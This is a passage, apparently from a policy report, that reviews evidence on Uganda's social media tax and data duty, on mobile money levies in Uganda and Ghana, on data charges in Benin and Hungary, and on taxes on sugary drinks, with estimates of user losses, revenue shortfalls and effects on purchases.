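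The telecom companies mostly enforced the tax by cutting the connection when a customer tried to open a listed site. The blocked sites varied by company. Africell tried to block Telegram, but MTN did not, and Uganda Telecom and Smile Communications blocked no social media. MTN also appeared to block all traffic to the IP addresses of Facebook, WhatsApp, Twitter, Instagram and Snapchat.

Snapchat's website shared its IP address with about 300,000 other website names hosted by Google, so blocking that address also blocked sites the tax did not cover. Xynou and colleagues tried a sample of these, and none loaded. Most MTN customers never noticed, because their phones reached the web through an MTN server that looked sites up by name and so got past the address block. The same server let customers who had not paid the tax open facebook.com, one of the main sites the blocking was meant to stop.

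A customer could also use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides from the telecom company which sites and apps a person uses. MTN announced that telecom companies would block VPNs that the authorities linked to untaxed use, unless the customer had paid the tax. Xynou and colleagues found that MTN blocked VPN servers using OpenVPN, a common VPN technology. It also blocked the website of Tor, a free tool that hides traffic by passing it through several computers, but the Tor network still worked. By February 2019 the authorities conceded that trying to block VPNs was futile, according to 256 Business News' *Uganda sees mixed fortunes from new telecom taxes* (2019).

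Evidence on how many people used VPNs is weak. Doris Akol, who ran the Uganda Revenue Authority, blamed VPNs and Wi-Fi for the disappointing revenue in PML Daily's *URA hurting as more Ugandans continue to dodge social media tax* (2019), but she had an interest in blaming evasion because her agency had missed its target. Mwesigwa writes that VPN use had been growing since the 2016 shutdown but gives no numbers. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) noted that news sites lost little traffic after the tax began. Readers may have turned to VPNs, or the sites may never have depended on social media.

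Akol also said that the people avoiding the tax were those who could afford it, and that they pointed to government waste and corruption. This is one official's impression, but it fits the ways people avoided the tax, since Wi-Fi is easiest to find in offices, universities and cafes, and a VPN takes some knowledge to set up.

### Who stopped using Twitter

Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld made the most careful estimate of how many people gave up social media. They collected tweets with a location attached from 50 countries and territories in sub-Saharan Africa, using a feed that carried an estimated third to half of all such tweets. They counted how many different people tweeted in each country every ten days, and excluded the fifth of countries with the fewest users.

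Comparing Uganda before and after July 2018 would mix up the tax with anything else that was changing Twitter use in the region. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld therefore used a synthetic control, a method that compares a place where a policy began with a weighted mix of similar places where it did not. In symbols:

effect_t = U_t − Σ w_j·C_jt

U_t is the outcome in Uganda in period t, such as the number of Twitter users on a logarithmic scale. C_jt is the same outcome in country j, w_j is that country's weight, and Σ is the sum over the comparison countries. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld chose the weights that made the mix follow Uganda most closely before the tax. Rwanda, Kenya and Ghana received the largest weights. If the mix would have kept following Uganda without the tax, any gap that opens after July 2018 is the effect of the tax.

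They then repeated the exercise for each comparison country as though it had introduced a tax on the same date, to see how large a gap can appear by chance. Uganda's fall in users was outside the middle 95% of the gaps estimated for those countries.

| Outcome in Uganda | Estimated change after the tax |
|---|---|
| Twitter users | −12.7% |
| New accounts | −20.1% |
| Users who averaged under one tweet a day | −17.8% |
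| Users without an Apple device | −16.8% |
| Tweets that mention protests or similar action | +31.3% |
| Users who post such tweets | +17.1% |
| Protests and riots | +46.7% |

Occasional users left in larger numbers, as one would expect with a flat daily charge. So did people without an Apple device, which Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld use as a rough sign of lower income. They read the results as showing that for 10% to 20% of users, a day of Twitter was worth less than 200 shillings in most periods. The true figure is probably higher. One payment opened every app on the list, so people who paid for WhatsApp also got Twitter. Others kept tweeting through a VPN, and they would still count as users as long as their tweets carried a location. The 13% therefore counts only people who stopped tweeting and leaves out those who stayed without paying.

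Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld also warn that they measured only the short run and cannot rule out that another event at the same time caused the changes. One possibility is a tax on mobile money, which began on the same day. People needed mobile money to pay the OTT tax. Twitter users who share their location are also a small group, probably better off than the average Ugandan on WhatsApp. If so, the fall in use across all social media may have been larger.

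### More protest, not less

Tweets about collective action, with words such as "protest" and "rally", rose by almost a third, while tweets with other political words, such as "president" or "government", did not rise meaningfully. The president had wanted the tax to reduce political gossip, so the rise was the opposite of what he intended.

Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld offer two explanations, one of which is that the tax may have given people a shared grievance to organise around. In its first ten days, more than 30% of tweets about collective action contained the word "tax", compared with less than 5% normally. Kyagulanyi led protests against the tax and used the hashtag #ThisTaxMustGo.

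Their other explanation is that the tax changed who was left on Twitter. People are more likely to join a protest if many of their contacts are joining. If those most willing to protest also value Twitter most, the tax drives off mainly people who would have stayed at home. The remaining users then see a larger share of their contacts taking part, and more of them join in. If the keenest protesters valued Twitter least, the same reasoning would predict fewer protests. The data give some support to the first case, because owners of Apple devices and long-standing users, who were less likely to leave, had already tweeted more about collective action before the tax.

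Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld cannot tell which explanation matters more, and the evidence on protests is weaker than the evidence on users. They averaged counts from two databases of political events, one of which contains only 45 Ugandan protests for the period studied, so a few more events would change the percentage a lot. The mobile money tax also led to protests, and the police arrested Kyagulanyi several times after the protests began, which may have led to more. The effect was largest in the first 100 days.

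Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld published the study in *World Development* in 2022. The abstract, reproduced on Steinert-Threlkeld's *Publications* page, still reports a 13% fall in users and larger effects among poorer and less frequent users. It no longer gives figures for the increases in tweets and protests, which it dates only to "around the onset of the tax". The 31% and 47% figures come from the 2019 draft and deserve less weight than the fall in users.

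Similar charges in other countries also met protest, and most did not last. Benin introduced a social media tax in 2018 and withdrew it after three days, according to Pollicy. Zambia planned a daily levy on internet calls. Council on Foreign Relations analysts list Zambia among the countries with such a tax in law, but Mwesigwa, writing later, reports that the government gave up its plan after a backlash. In October 2019 Lebanon's cabinet approved a charge of 20 US cents a day on WhatsApp calls. Protests broke out the same evening, and the government dropped the charge within hours. Prime Minister Saad Hariri resigned before the end of the month, though Lebanon's economic crisis had angered people long before the charge. None of these charges lasted long enough to show how people would have changed their use. They suggest that a small daily fee on a chat app angers people more than its size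 would explain, perhaps because they notice it every day.

### How many people went offline

Uganda had 18.5 million internet subscriptions when the tax began, or about 47 for every 100 people. The Uganda Communications Commission, the industry regulator, reported that the number of users fell by 3 million in the first three months, according to 256 Business News. *Impact of taxation on social media in Africa* (2019), a report by the consultancy Analysys Mason, gives the regulator's figure as 15.7%, which is consistent with that drop.

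Other counts differ. CIMA reports that the share of Ugandans online fell from 47% to 35% in the same three months, which would be nearly 5 million people. Mwesigwa also gives 5 million, but over the first year, while Global Voices' *A look into Uganda's digital services tax* (2023) puts the loss at about 2.5 million subscriptions. Global Voices' *Taxing dissent* (2019) cites a drop of "at least 30 percent, about 3 million users", but if Uganda started with 18.5 million, 3 million would be only about 16%. The fall was therefore between 14% and 27%, and the lower half of that range is better supported because it comes from the regulator's early count.

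None of these figures has a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the fall the tax caused. They also count subscriptions, not people, so somebody with two SIM cards who let one lapse would appear as a loss. Still, the drop came straight after the tax began, and its lower end is close to the 13% that Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld estimated for Twitter by a different method.

The regulator counted internet subscriptions in general, though the tax covered only social media. Customers who refused to pay could still have used search engines, news sites and email. If several million gave up their connection anyway, social media was probably their main reason for buying data, and the tax led them to lose the rest of the internet as well. CIMA's *Social media taxes a financial barrier for independent voices* describes an analysis by the consultancy Research ICT Solutions, which found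 that rural areas, where incomes are lower, suffered most. Journalists told CIMA that readers and sources responded to them much less on social media.

Analysys Mason attributes the size of the reaction to users being charged for a service that had been free. It argues that such a charge cuts demand more than a small rise in an existing price would. Price elasticity can't measure this effect because a price rise from zero can't be expressed as a percentage.

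Uganda later regained all the subscriptions it had lost, and by December 2020 it had 21.4 million. That was less than 3 million more than when the tax began, which Mwesigwa reads as a sign that the tax slowed growth. It may have, but nobody has estimated how fast subscriptions would have grown without the tax, and the pandemic gave people new reasons to be online in 2020.

### Revenue against target

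By the end of July 2018, weeks after the tax began, the government had lowered its revenue projection to 284 billion shillings a year. It collected far less.

| Financial year (July to June) | Target, in shillings | Collected, in shillings |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 284 billion | 49.5 billion (17%) |
| 2019/20 | about 100 billion | about 60 billion (60%) |
| 2020/21 | no separate figure | no separate figure |

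The figures in the first row come from the Uganda Revenue Authority, and The Citizen's *Uganda's social media tax falls short of expected amount* (2019) reports the same numbers. The figures in the second row are rougher. Mwesigwa gives second-year revenue as $16.3 million, or about 60 billion shillings at the exchange rate Mwesigwa uses for the first year. The target comes from *OTT tax fails as URA proposes tax on internet bundles*, a post on the technology blog Techjaja. The authority's *Annual Press Brief* (2021) does not list the tax separately for the third year. Based on the totals in that brief, the OTT tax supplied about 0.3% of Uganda's revenue in its first year.

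The tax brought in about 28 billion shillings in the second half of its first year, up from 21 billion in the first half. Some people may have come back because their anger had faded or because they were tired of working around the block.

At 200 shillings a day, about 680,000 people paying every day would have produced the first year's 49.5 billion shillings. Far more people than that paid sometimes. In December 2020, 13.7 million subscribers paid at least once, though the number was under 10 million in most months of the tax. If only 5 million people paid in a typical month of the first year, they each paid for about four days that month on average. The typical payer therefore paid for only an occasional day, and either stayed off social media the rest of the month or used it without paying.

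Lost users alone cannot explain the shortfall. Revenue was less than a fifth of the target, yet if Twitter users were typical, nearly nine in ten users were still active in any ten-day period. The rest of the shortfall came from avoidance, people paying only on some days, and an unrealistic target, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. The revenue authority mainly blamed avoidance.

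### Why the revenue authority asked for a tax on data

Some officials had doubts early on. Frank Tumwebaze, the minister for information technology, said in January 2019 that the finance ministry may have misguided his ministry about the tax, and promised a study of its effects. Ocaido reports that in January 2020 Akol told Parliament's finance committee that the tax was "highly evaded" and "not performing well". Akol asked for a tax on internet data instead.

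Akol's reason was that a data tax is easier to collect. To collect the OTT tax, a telecom company had to know which app a customer was using, which a VPN hides. For a data tax, the company only needs to know how much data it has sold. As TechCabal points out, customers pay the tax when they buy the data, so using a VPN doesn't avoid it. A data tax also reaches Wi-Fi, at least indirectly, because the owner of the connection has to buy the data.

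The government agreed, and a 12% tax on data replaced the OTT tax on 1 July 2021. A table of the 2021 changes in Business Focus' *Excise Duty Amendments* (2021) lists raising revenue and easier collection among the reasons and does not mention gossip. A tax on data could not have targeted gossip, since it applies equally to an insult on Facebook and a school lesson on video. Data for medical and education services were exempt, but that exemption also requires someone to tell one kind of use from another. *Moving OTT to data will stifle Internet use*, an editorial in Uganda's Daily Monitor, argued that the government should drop the tax altogether and find the money elsewhere.

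A tax on AI companies that register and pay would need no blocking, because the companies could add it to users' bills. If a foreign chatbot company refused to pay, a government would have to do what Uganda tried and order telecom companies to block a list of named services, and users could get round that with a VPN too. A flat charge per day or month would probably drive away the poorest and lightest users first.

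## Taxes on mobile data and mobile money

One Ugandan government analysis found that 8 million of the country's 20 million internet subscribers were dodging the social media tax, according to WeeTracker's *The Plan B For Uganda's Foiled Social Media Levy Is Full Internet*. PML Daily (2021) reported that the finance ministry intended the data duty that replaced the tax in July 2021 partly to catch them.

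Uganda had moved from taxing a service to taxing an input, the data people need to use that service. Every app needs data, so customers cannot avoid the tax by switching to an app the government has not listed. But the government can no longer tax only the use it objects to.

### Uganda's data duty since 2021

The duty is 12% of the net price of data, and 18% VAT applies to the price plus the duty, so data with a net price of 1,000 shillings cost about 1,322. The Star (2021) noted that it was unclear how anyone would identify the exempt medical and education data.

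A percentage duty costs occasional users less than a flat daily charge. In the social media tax's first year, the typical payer paid it on roughly four days a month, which came to about 800 shillings. To pay as much under the duty, they would have to buy data with a net price of nearly 6,700 shillings a month. The duty also gives people a reason to use less data on the days they are online, which the daily tax did not.

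How much of the duty customers paid depended on their provider. Roke Telkom, a small internet provider, passed on the full 12%, raising one monthly bundle from 250,000 to 280,000 shillings and another from 650,000 to 728,000, according to a customer's post that Mwesigwa reproduces. Liquid Intelligent Technologies, another provider, also raised its prices, and its chief executive complained of losing new customers because of the duty (TechJaja's *12% Tax on the internet pushes Liquid Intelligent technologies to increase data*). But MTN and Airtel, which together serve more than 99% of mobile subscribers, said they would absorb the duty until they had assessed its effect, according to ITWeb Africa's *Uganda enforces a new 12% excise duty tax on data bundles*. Most Ugandans may therefore have seen no price rise in July 2021.

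Data use has grown quickly since then. The Uganda Communications Commission counted 138.5 million gigabytes of traffic in the first quarter of 2023, up 51% from a year earlier, and use per subscriber rose from 3.88 to 5.10 gigabytes. MTN's traffic grew by 51.2% in 2025 while its data revenue grew by 28.8%, according to PC Tech Magazine's *MTN Uganda Posts Record Ush 1.9tn EBITDA*. Revenue per gigabyte must have fallen by about 15%, so data became cheaper even with the duty. Figures for early 2026 will be harder to interpret because the government ordered operators to suspend internet services on 13 January, before the general election, according to the Internet Society.

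This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from the duty. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, found in 2019 that a 10% cut in the cost of mobile broadband in Africa could raise adoption by a little over 3%. If the same ratio holds for price rises, a 12% duty that customers pay in full would cut the number of users by about 4%. A loss of that size would be hard to detect amid growth of 51% a year.

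The fullest study of the duty is the Uganda Communications Commission's *Impact of the Current Telecommunications Taxation Policy on the Communications Sector* (2026). Consultants carried it out for the regulator using a survey, interviews and statistical models, with more than 1,400 respondents. It describes demand as "moderately elastic". In focus groups, people more often described downgrading than disconnecting. Young people in Jinja said they now bought bundles only big enough for WhatsApp, and students in Mbale waited for free Wi-Fi on campus or in town. Participants knew the study was about taxes, and some were remembering the social media tax, so their accounts are better evidence of how people economise than of how many do.

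The study recommends cutting the duty to 5%, along with VAT on data, and forecasts that government revenue would eventually rise. The duty alone could not produce that rise, because cutting it from 12% to 5% would lower the final price by about 6%, while data sales would have to grow 2.4-fold for the duty to raise as much as before. Any gain would have to come from VAT and from the wider growth that cheaper data might bring, which is much harder to forecast. The regulator also has a mandate to expand the industry it is studying.

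The data duty almost certainly raises much more than the social media tax ever did, though its revenue is hard to trace. The government expected 60 billion shillings in the first year, about what the social media tax had raised in its second. Revenue from all telecom taxes rose from 836 billion shillings in 2019/20 to 1.49 trillion in 2024/25, according to Garcia Hiernaux (2026), in *Telecom Data Becomes Uganda's New Tax Goldmine as URA Plugs Revenue Leakages*, an article from a company that sells systems for monitoring telecom traffic. That total also includes taxes on calls and mobile money, so MTN's accounts are a better guide. Its data revenue reached 1 trillion shillings in 2025, and a 12% duty on that would be more than 100 billion shillings from one company.

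### Charges by the megabyte in Benin and Hungary

In August 2018, a decree in Benin set a fee of 5 CFA francs, a little under one US cent, for every megabyte used on services such as Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, and added 5% to the price of texts and calls, Quartz reported. At that rate, Uganda's tax of 200 shillings a day would have covered about six megabytes. The tax on a gigabyte of social media would have been 5,000 francs, one-eighth of the monthly minimum wage, which Face2Face Africa puts at about 40,000 francs.

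Activists in Benin objected that the fee would fall hardest on the poor, and civil society groups called it a way to silence critics. More than 7,000 people signed a petition, and protesters held sit-ins around the city under the hashtag #TaxePasMesMo, "don't tax my megabytes". The decree took effect on 19 September and the government cancelled it within days (Mail & Guardian's *Benin repeals social media tax after protests* (2018)). As with Uganda's social media tax, users could have avoided the fee with a VPN, which would have hidden which data came from Facebook.

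Hungary's plan avoided this weakness by covering all data. In October 2014 the government of Viktor Orbán proposed a charge of 150 forints (about 60 US cents) per gigabyte. Internet providers would formally have paid it, but they would have passed the cost on to their customers, as the digital rights group EDRi argued in *Hungary's Internet tax postponed but not yet abolished* (2014). The government expected to raise about $80 million a year, mostly from companies, according to Netimperative.

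The BBC's *Hungary internet tax cancelled after mass protests* reported that demonstrators threw old computer parts at the headquarters of Orbán's party. The government then offered to cap the charge at 700 forints a month for individuals and 5,000 for companies. A household would have reached the cap after less than five gigabytes, so for most connected homes the charge would have worked like a fixed monthly fee.

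The offer did not calm people. Up to 100,000 marched through Budapest two days after the first protest, and Orbán withdrew the plan that week. He said people were questioning "the rationale of the issue" rather than opposing a tax as such, according to DW's *Hungary's Orban scraps planned Internet tax* (2014). Critics believed the government wanted to curb dissent, as critics in Benin believed of theirs, even though Hungary's tax would have treated every website alike. Taxing an input does not remove that suspicion when people already distrust the government.

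Uganda's duty, which covers all data as Hungary's would have, has lasted more than five years. WeeTracker guessed that the social media tax had left Ugandans too numb to complain. It probably also helped that customers make no separate payment, have no apps blocked, and in most cases may have seen no immediate price change.

### Uganda's tax on mobile money

Data traffic measures how much people use the internet, but not what they do instead when it costs more. Such shifts are easier to study with mobile money, because the companies record every transfer and researchers can compare those records with bank and cash data. Customers give cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits their phone account. They can then send the money to another phone, and the recipient can withdraw it as cash from an agent.

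On 1 July 2018, the day its social media tax began, Uganda introduced a 1% tax on mobile money deposits, transfers and withdrawals. After protests, the government cut the rate to 0.5% and applied it only to withdrawals. The International Centre for Tax and Development still listed that rate in 2024 (ICTD 2024). The central bank told legislators that transactions in the first two weeks of July were worth 672 billion shillings less than in the same weeks of June (256 Business News' *Mobile Money transactions fall $154 million after new tax* (2018)). Some people had probably made payments early, in June, to avoid the tax, which would make the drop larger than the lasting effect.

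Spadavecchia, Mugume and Apaa (2025), in *Mobile money tax*, followed users for longer. They had more than 50 million transactions from 2018, covering one of the two companies that dominate the market, and knew the home district of about 1.5 million users. They reasoned that people would find it easier to leave mobile money where banks were close at hand, and used the number of cash machines (ATMs) for each district's area as a measure. They then compared users in the most ATM-rich districts with everybody else, before and after the tax:

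Y_idt = α_i + α_t + β·(Post_t × High_d) + ε_idt

Y_idt is the log of the amount that user i in district d sent, received, deposited or withdrew in period t. The term α_i removes each user's normal level of use, and α_t removes changes that affected everyone. Post_t is 1 after the tax and 0 before, High_d is 1 in ATM-rich districts and 0 elsewhere, and ε_idt is the remaining variation.

The estimate of β was between −4% and −12%, depending on the type of transaction. This is the extra fall in ATM-rich districts, so the total fall there was larger if users elsewhere cut back too. For example, if use fell by 10% elsewhere, a β of −12% would mean a fall of about 21% in ATM-rich districts. The sample contains only users who made a given type of transaction both before and after the tax, so the estimate leaves out people who gave it up altogether. The main doubt is whether something else, most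 obviously the social media tax, affected the ATM-rich districts differently in July 2018. These districts are mostly urban and probably had more people using the taxed apps.

The bank data make that explanation less likely. After the tax, the number of banking agents, who accept deposits on behalf of banks, grew faster in districts with many ATMs. The central bank issued more notes to bank branches there, and the banks with the most ATMs saw withdrawals rise. Spadavecchia and colleagues conclude that people began saving in banks and paying in cash, which the social media tax would not obviously have caused.

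Average balances in mobile money accounts also fell and did not recover when the government halved the rate. Spadavecchia and colleagues attribute this to confusion and lost trust. The reduced tax also gave people a reason not to deposit money, because they would have to pay to withdraw it.

People with money and a bank nearby could avoid the mobile money tax more easily than others. In interviews by the UN Capital Development Fund (UNCDF) with 303 people in western and central Uganda, many users seemed to have moved to bank agents, whose withdrawals carried no comparable tax, but people on lower incomes had less access to them. The sample was not random, but the pattern fits the transaction records. During the pandemic, banks also began handling large transfers and utility payments free of charge, a tax adviser told The EastAfrican (*Unpopular mobile money excise duty pricks Uganda coffers*).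 The social media tax had driven people with cheaper phones and less frequent users off Twitter, whereas many poorer mobile money users stayed and paid because they had no alternative. Both outcomes are bad for the poor, but counting lost users would reveal only the harm on Twitter.

### Ghana's electronic transfer levy

Ghana's government proposed a 1.75% levy on electronic transfers. After protests and the rejection of its budget, it began collecting the levy at 1.5% in May 2022, then cut the rate to 1% in January 2023. Before the December 2024 election, both main parties promised to abolish the levy, and the new government did so in spring 2025.

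The first 100 cedis a person sent each day were exempt, which favored small daily transfers over larger, occasional ones. A trader who sent 100 cedis every day for a week paid nothing, while one who sent 700 cedis in a single transfer paid 1.5% on 600, or nine cedis. The government never raised the threshold, so inflation eroded its value. *Ghana's e-levy* (Gallien and Hearson, 2025) reports that the threshold gave the very poorest some protection, but low-income users still carried the heaviest burden. Anyidoho, in *New data on the e-levy in Ghana*, also found that the levy hit the poor hardest, although advocates of such taxes had presented them as a way to reach informal businesses that supposedly paid no tax.

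Two studies estimate how far transactions fell, both without an untaxed comparison group because the levy covered the whole country. Takyi (2025), in *The impact of electronic levy on mobile money transactions*, used monthly data from January 2019 to forecast transactions without the levy and compared the forecast with actual use up to February 2023. The value of transactions was about 47% lower than forecast and their number 24% lower, though the gap narrowed over time. *The Impact of Ghana's Electronic Transfer Levy (E-Levy) on Mobile Money Adoption* (2026) looked for breaks in the trend between September 2018 and December 2025. Each percentage point of levy was associated with a fall of about 22% in value and 7% in number, which implies falls of roughly 31% and 10% at the original 1.5% rate.

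The studies disagree about the size of the fall, which is unsurprising because Ghana was also in an economic crisis that a forecast from earlier years could not have fully accounted for. They agree that the value of transactions fell much more than the number, so the average payment shrank, by about 30% on Takyi's figures. One would expect this if people split payments to stay under the exemption or sent large sums another way. The 2026 paper found that users shifted significantly to GH-Link, an untaxed payment network that connects banks. ISSER, a research institute at the University of Ghana, found that about one in four businesses it studied helped customers reduce the levy, often by routing payments between agents or through cash withdrawals.

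Mobile money use then recovered. Abounabhan, a researcher at ICTD, notes that the recovery coincided with the cut in the rate. Carreras, Diouf and Niesten (2024), in *The Ghana E-Levy*, report that the levy had a positive long-term effect on mobile money use, especially on payments to registered merchants. A tax is unlikely to make people use the taxed service more, so use probably rose because mobile money was growing anyway and the levy exempted those merchant payments. Scarpini, Santoro and colleagues (2024), in *The E-Levy and Merchant Payment Exemption in Ghana*, found that the exemption appeared to shift payments from personal to merchant accounts, though cash remained common.

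The 2026 paper found no significant jump in use after the repeal. Its data cover only the first nine months, and by then use had already recovered, so there may have been little to regain. People who had switched to other ways of paying may also have seen no reason to come back.

### Revenue, and what a broad tax cannot do

Government forecasts were badly wrong for all three taxes below, and not always in the same direction. The Ugandan figures come from 256 Business News and the Ghanaian ones from Gallien and Hearson.

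| Tax | Forecast | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda's social media tax, July to December 2018 | 135 billion shillings | 21 billion shillings (16%) |
| Uganda's mobile money tax, July to December 2018 | 51 billion shillings | 105 billion shillings (206%) |
| Ghana's electronic transfer levy, initial target | 6.96 billion cedis | about 0.8 billion cedis (12%) |

The Ugandan comparison is the most useful, because the same companies collected both taxes from many of the same people over the same six months. The mobile money tax raised five times as much. Customers could hide their use of WhatsApp from the telecom company, but the company recorded every mobile money withdrawal. Gallien and Hearson blame Ghana's shortfall on poor forecasting rather than failed collection. The levy still raised about $129 million a year, around 1% of all tax revenue.

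Governments have good reasons to like such taxes. A few companies collect them automatically from millions of people whom income tax rarely reaches. Records from Ghana's levy also helped the revenue authority identify users who were moving large sums without being registered for income tax. Gallien and Hearson think losing those records may matter more than losing the revenue.

Governments can also keep taxing the same industry because the taxes are easy to collect. A Ugandan operator told the regulator's consultants that farm produce goes untaxed in practice while "telecom is easy to track". GSMA's *Mobile Sector Taxation* (2025) estimates that taxes and fees take 68% of a typical Ugandan mobile company's pre-tax profit, compared with 39% in retail finance. The GSMA represents mobile operators, and its figure probably overstates what operators themselves pay. It leaves out VAT on the grounds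 that customers pay it, but includes the 12% duty, which customers may also pay.

A tax on transactions is also the same however much a person earns from them. A shopkeeper who withdraws a million shillings of takings and keeps 5% as profit pays 5,000 shillings under a 0.5% tax, which is a tenth of the profit. A consultant who withdraws the same sum and keeps half of it pays 1% of the profit. The rate is also the same whether a fraudster is withdrawing money or a family is withdrawing school fees.

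The data duty has a similar but less obvious fault. It rises with the price of data, and text messages need very little data. A rumour on WhatsApp costs almost nothing in duty, while an hour-long video lesson may cost hundreds of times as much. The young people in Jinja who cut back kept WhatsApp and gave up other online activities. If Museveni still wanted to reduce gossip, the duty discouraged nearly everything else first. Even the type of app is a poor guide to what people use it for. When the consultants asked university staff and students how they used data, 26% named streaming, and the consultants supposed that many were looking up things they had not understood in class.

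A tax on the computing power or electricity behind AI would have the same strengths and fault. An AI company could not avoid it by renaming its service or hiding its traffic, though it could move the work to computers abroad. But the tax would be far higher on a student's long research task than on a short scam message.

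## Taxes on sugary drinks

A government can tax the sugar in a drink without knowing anything about the buyer, because the label gives the amount in grams and the harm grows with the amount. Taxes on sugary drinks have a better record than the African taxes on apps, data and mobile money. Purchases fell in most of the places researchers have studied, and in the United Kingdom manufacturers removed almost half the sugar from the drinks covered by the tax.

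*Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases* (Kaplan, White and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight US jurisdictions and more than 50 countries had a tax on sugary drinks by November 2022. Philadelphia and several other American cities charge a flat sum per ounce, so a mildly sweet iced tea is taxed at the same rate as a cola. The UK sets its rate by sugar content. Makers pay nothing on a drink with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, one rate from 5 grams, and a higher rate from 8 grams. A maker who halves the sugar in a drink may owe nothing in the UK but would owe as much as before under a flat tax.

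### Philadelphia's tax per ounce

Philadelphia has charged distributors 1.5 cents per ounce (about 30 millilitres) of sweetened drink since 1 January 2017. That comes to $1.01 on a two-litre bottle of soda, which cost $1.56 on average before the tax. The mayor, Jim Kenney, mainly wanted money for pre-school places, community schools and parks, which probably explains why the tax also covers diet drinks. Shoppers therefore cannot avoid it by switching from cola to diet cola.

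*Association of a Beverage Tax on Sugar-Sweetened and Artificially Sweetened Beverages* (Roberto and colleagues, 2019) and *The Impact of Soda Taxes* (Seiler, Tuchman and Yao, 2020) both used checkout data to measure the effect of taxes on sugary drinks, but reached different conclusions. The second paper was a draft, which the *Journal of Marketing Research* published in 2021.

| | Roberto and colleagues | Seiler and colleagues |
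|---|---|---|
| Stores | 291 chain supermarkets, mass merchandisers and pharmacies | 1,227 stores, including convenience stores, dollar stores and wholesale clubs |
| Comparison group | Baltimore | Stores more than six miles outside Philadelphia |
| Pass-through | 43% to 104%, depending on the type of store | 97% |
| Fall in sales inside the city | 51% | 46% |
| Share of that fall regained by stores outside | 24% | 52% |
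| Net fall in sales | 38% | 22% |

The teams found similar drops in sales within Philadelphia but disagree about how much sales rose in its suburbs. Roberto and colleagues counted extra sales only in neighbouring parts of Pennsylvania. Seiler and colleagues also had data from New Jersey, and they found extra sales up to six miles from the city line. Stores within two miles of the line each sold about 64,000 more ounces a week, while the average Philadelphia store sold 56,000 fewer. The wider data included shoppers whom the narrower data missed, so 22% is the better estimate of how much less people bought.

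Estimates of pass-through differ partly because one retailer listed the tax as a separate line on its receipts, which left it out of the recorded price. Seiler and colleagues added it back, and their figure agrees with prices that other researchers collected by hand. In *Association of a Sweetened Beverage Tax With Purchases of Beverages*, Bleich, Dunn and colleagues (2021) estimated that small independent shops had raised prices by more than the tax, with a pass-through of 137% two years after it began.

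Philadelphia's tax raised prices by 34%, and sales inside the city fell by 46%, a price elasticity of about 1.35. This figure matters for revenue because the city collects nothing on drinks bought in the suburbs. Many people shopped across the border, so the net fall in sales was 22%, an elasticity of about 0.65. This is the relevant figure for health, since drinks bought in the suburbs contain just as much sugar.

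Seiler and colleagues used the first elasticity to work out how revenue changes with the tax rate:

R = t·Q·(1 − 1.35 × 0.97t / 4.26)

R is revenue, t is the tax in cents per ounce, and Q is the number of ounces the city's stores sold before the tax. The original price was 4.26 cents an ounce, and 0.97 is the share of the tax passed on to shoppers, so the fraction is the percentage rise in price. Revenue peaks at a tax of 1.63 cents, very close to the rate the city chose. Kenney first proposed 3 cents, which would have raised only about 30% of the maximum, though a forecast so far from the actual rate is uncertain. If the tax had covered a much larger area, and everyone who now shops in the suburbs had gone back to buying in Philadelphia, the present rate would have raised 45% more.

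The city collected $79 million in 2017, against a forecast of $92 million. Uganda's social media tax and Ghana's transfer levy fell much further short of their forecasts.

Some people replaced taxed drinks with untaxed ones. Sales of bottled water did not change significantly, but sales of pure fruit juice, which has more sugar than most of the taxed drinks, rose by 9%. Seiler and colleagues estimate that people bought 22% less liquid and 15% less sugar from drinks, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

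### Other American cities

Kaplan and colleagues pooled store data from 2012 to early 2020 for five cities that tax sugary drinks: Boulder, Oakland, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Seattle. They compared each city with a synthetic control built from similar untaxed areas. Prices rose by 33.1%, with 92% of the tax passed on to shoppers, and purchases fell by 33%. The margin of error on that fall runs from about 2% to 64%, and the fall was not statistically significant in any single city. The evidence that purchases fell is good, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

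Kaplan and colleagues found no rise in sales across the border, which seems to contradict the Philadelphia results. But their border areas were large and contained 1,340 stores, compared with 496 in the taxed cities, so extra sales at the few stores nearest the city line would be hard to detect. Their margin of error allows for a rise of up to 8% in the border areas, which would cancel about two-thirds of the fall in the cities if the average store sold the same amount on both sides. They also left out diet drinks, which the Philadelphia tax covers.

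Berkeley, California, shows how much a small area can limit a tax's effect. The city covers 18 square miles, compared with Philadelphia's 134. Estimates of the share of the tax that shops passed on to customers range from 25% to 47%, and several researchers suspect that shops kept prices down because customers could easily go elsewhere. *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption*, a review of US studies, includes one estimate that sales in Berkeley fell by just 2.7%.

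Cook County, which includes Chicago, taxed sweetened drinks for four months in 2017. Powell and Leider (2020), in *Evaluation of Changes in Beverage Prices and Volume Sold*, found that sales fell while the tax was in force and returned to their earlier level after the repeal. People seem to have responded to the price, since a lasting change in their view of sugary drinks would have kept sales down.

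### How the UK levy changed the drinks

The British government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began collecting it in April 2018, at 18 pence per litre in the lower band and 24 pence in the upper band. With value-added tax, the upper rate added almost 58 pence to a two-litre bottle that often sold for £1. Makers had two years to avoid the charge by cutting sugar, and most did.

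In *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?*, Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp (2023) tracked the 100 leading brands using weekly sales at about 45,000 shops and other outlets. When the government announced the levy, dozens of these brands had more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and very few had between 4 and 5. By the time it took effect, the pattern had reversed. The only major brands that kept their recipes and paid the levy were the full-sugar versions of Coca-Cola and Pepsi and the energy drinks Monster and Red Bull.

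Brands changed their recipes at different times, so the researchers could compare each brand's sales with those of the brands that changed last. Two months after a new recipe appeared, the calories people bought from that brand were just over 50% lower than they would otherwise have been. The price and the number of litres sold barely changed. Brands did not advertise the change, and many buyers may not have noticed it.

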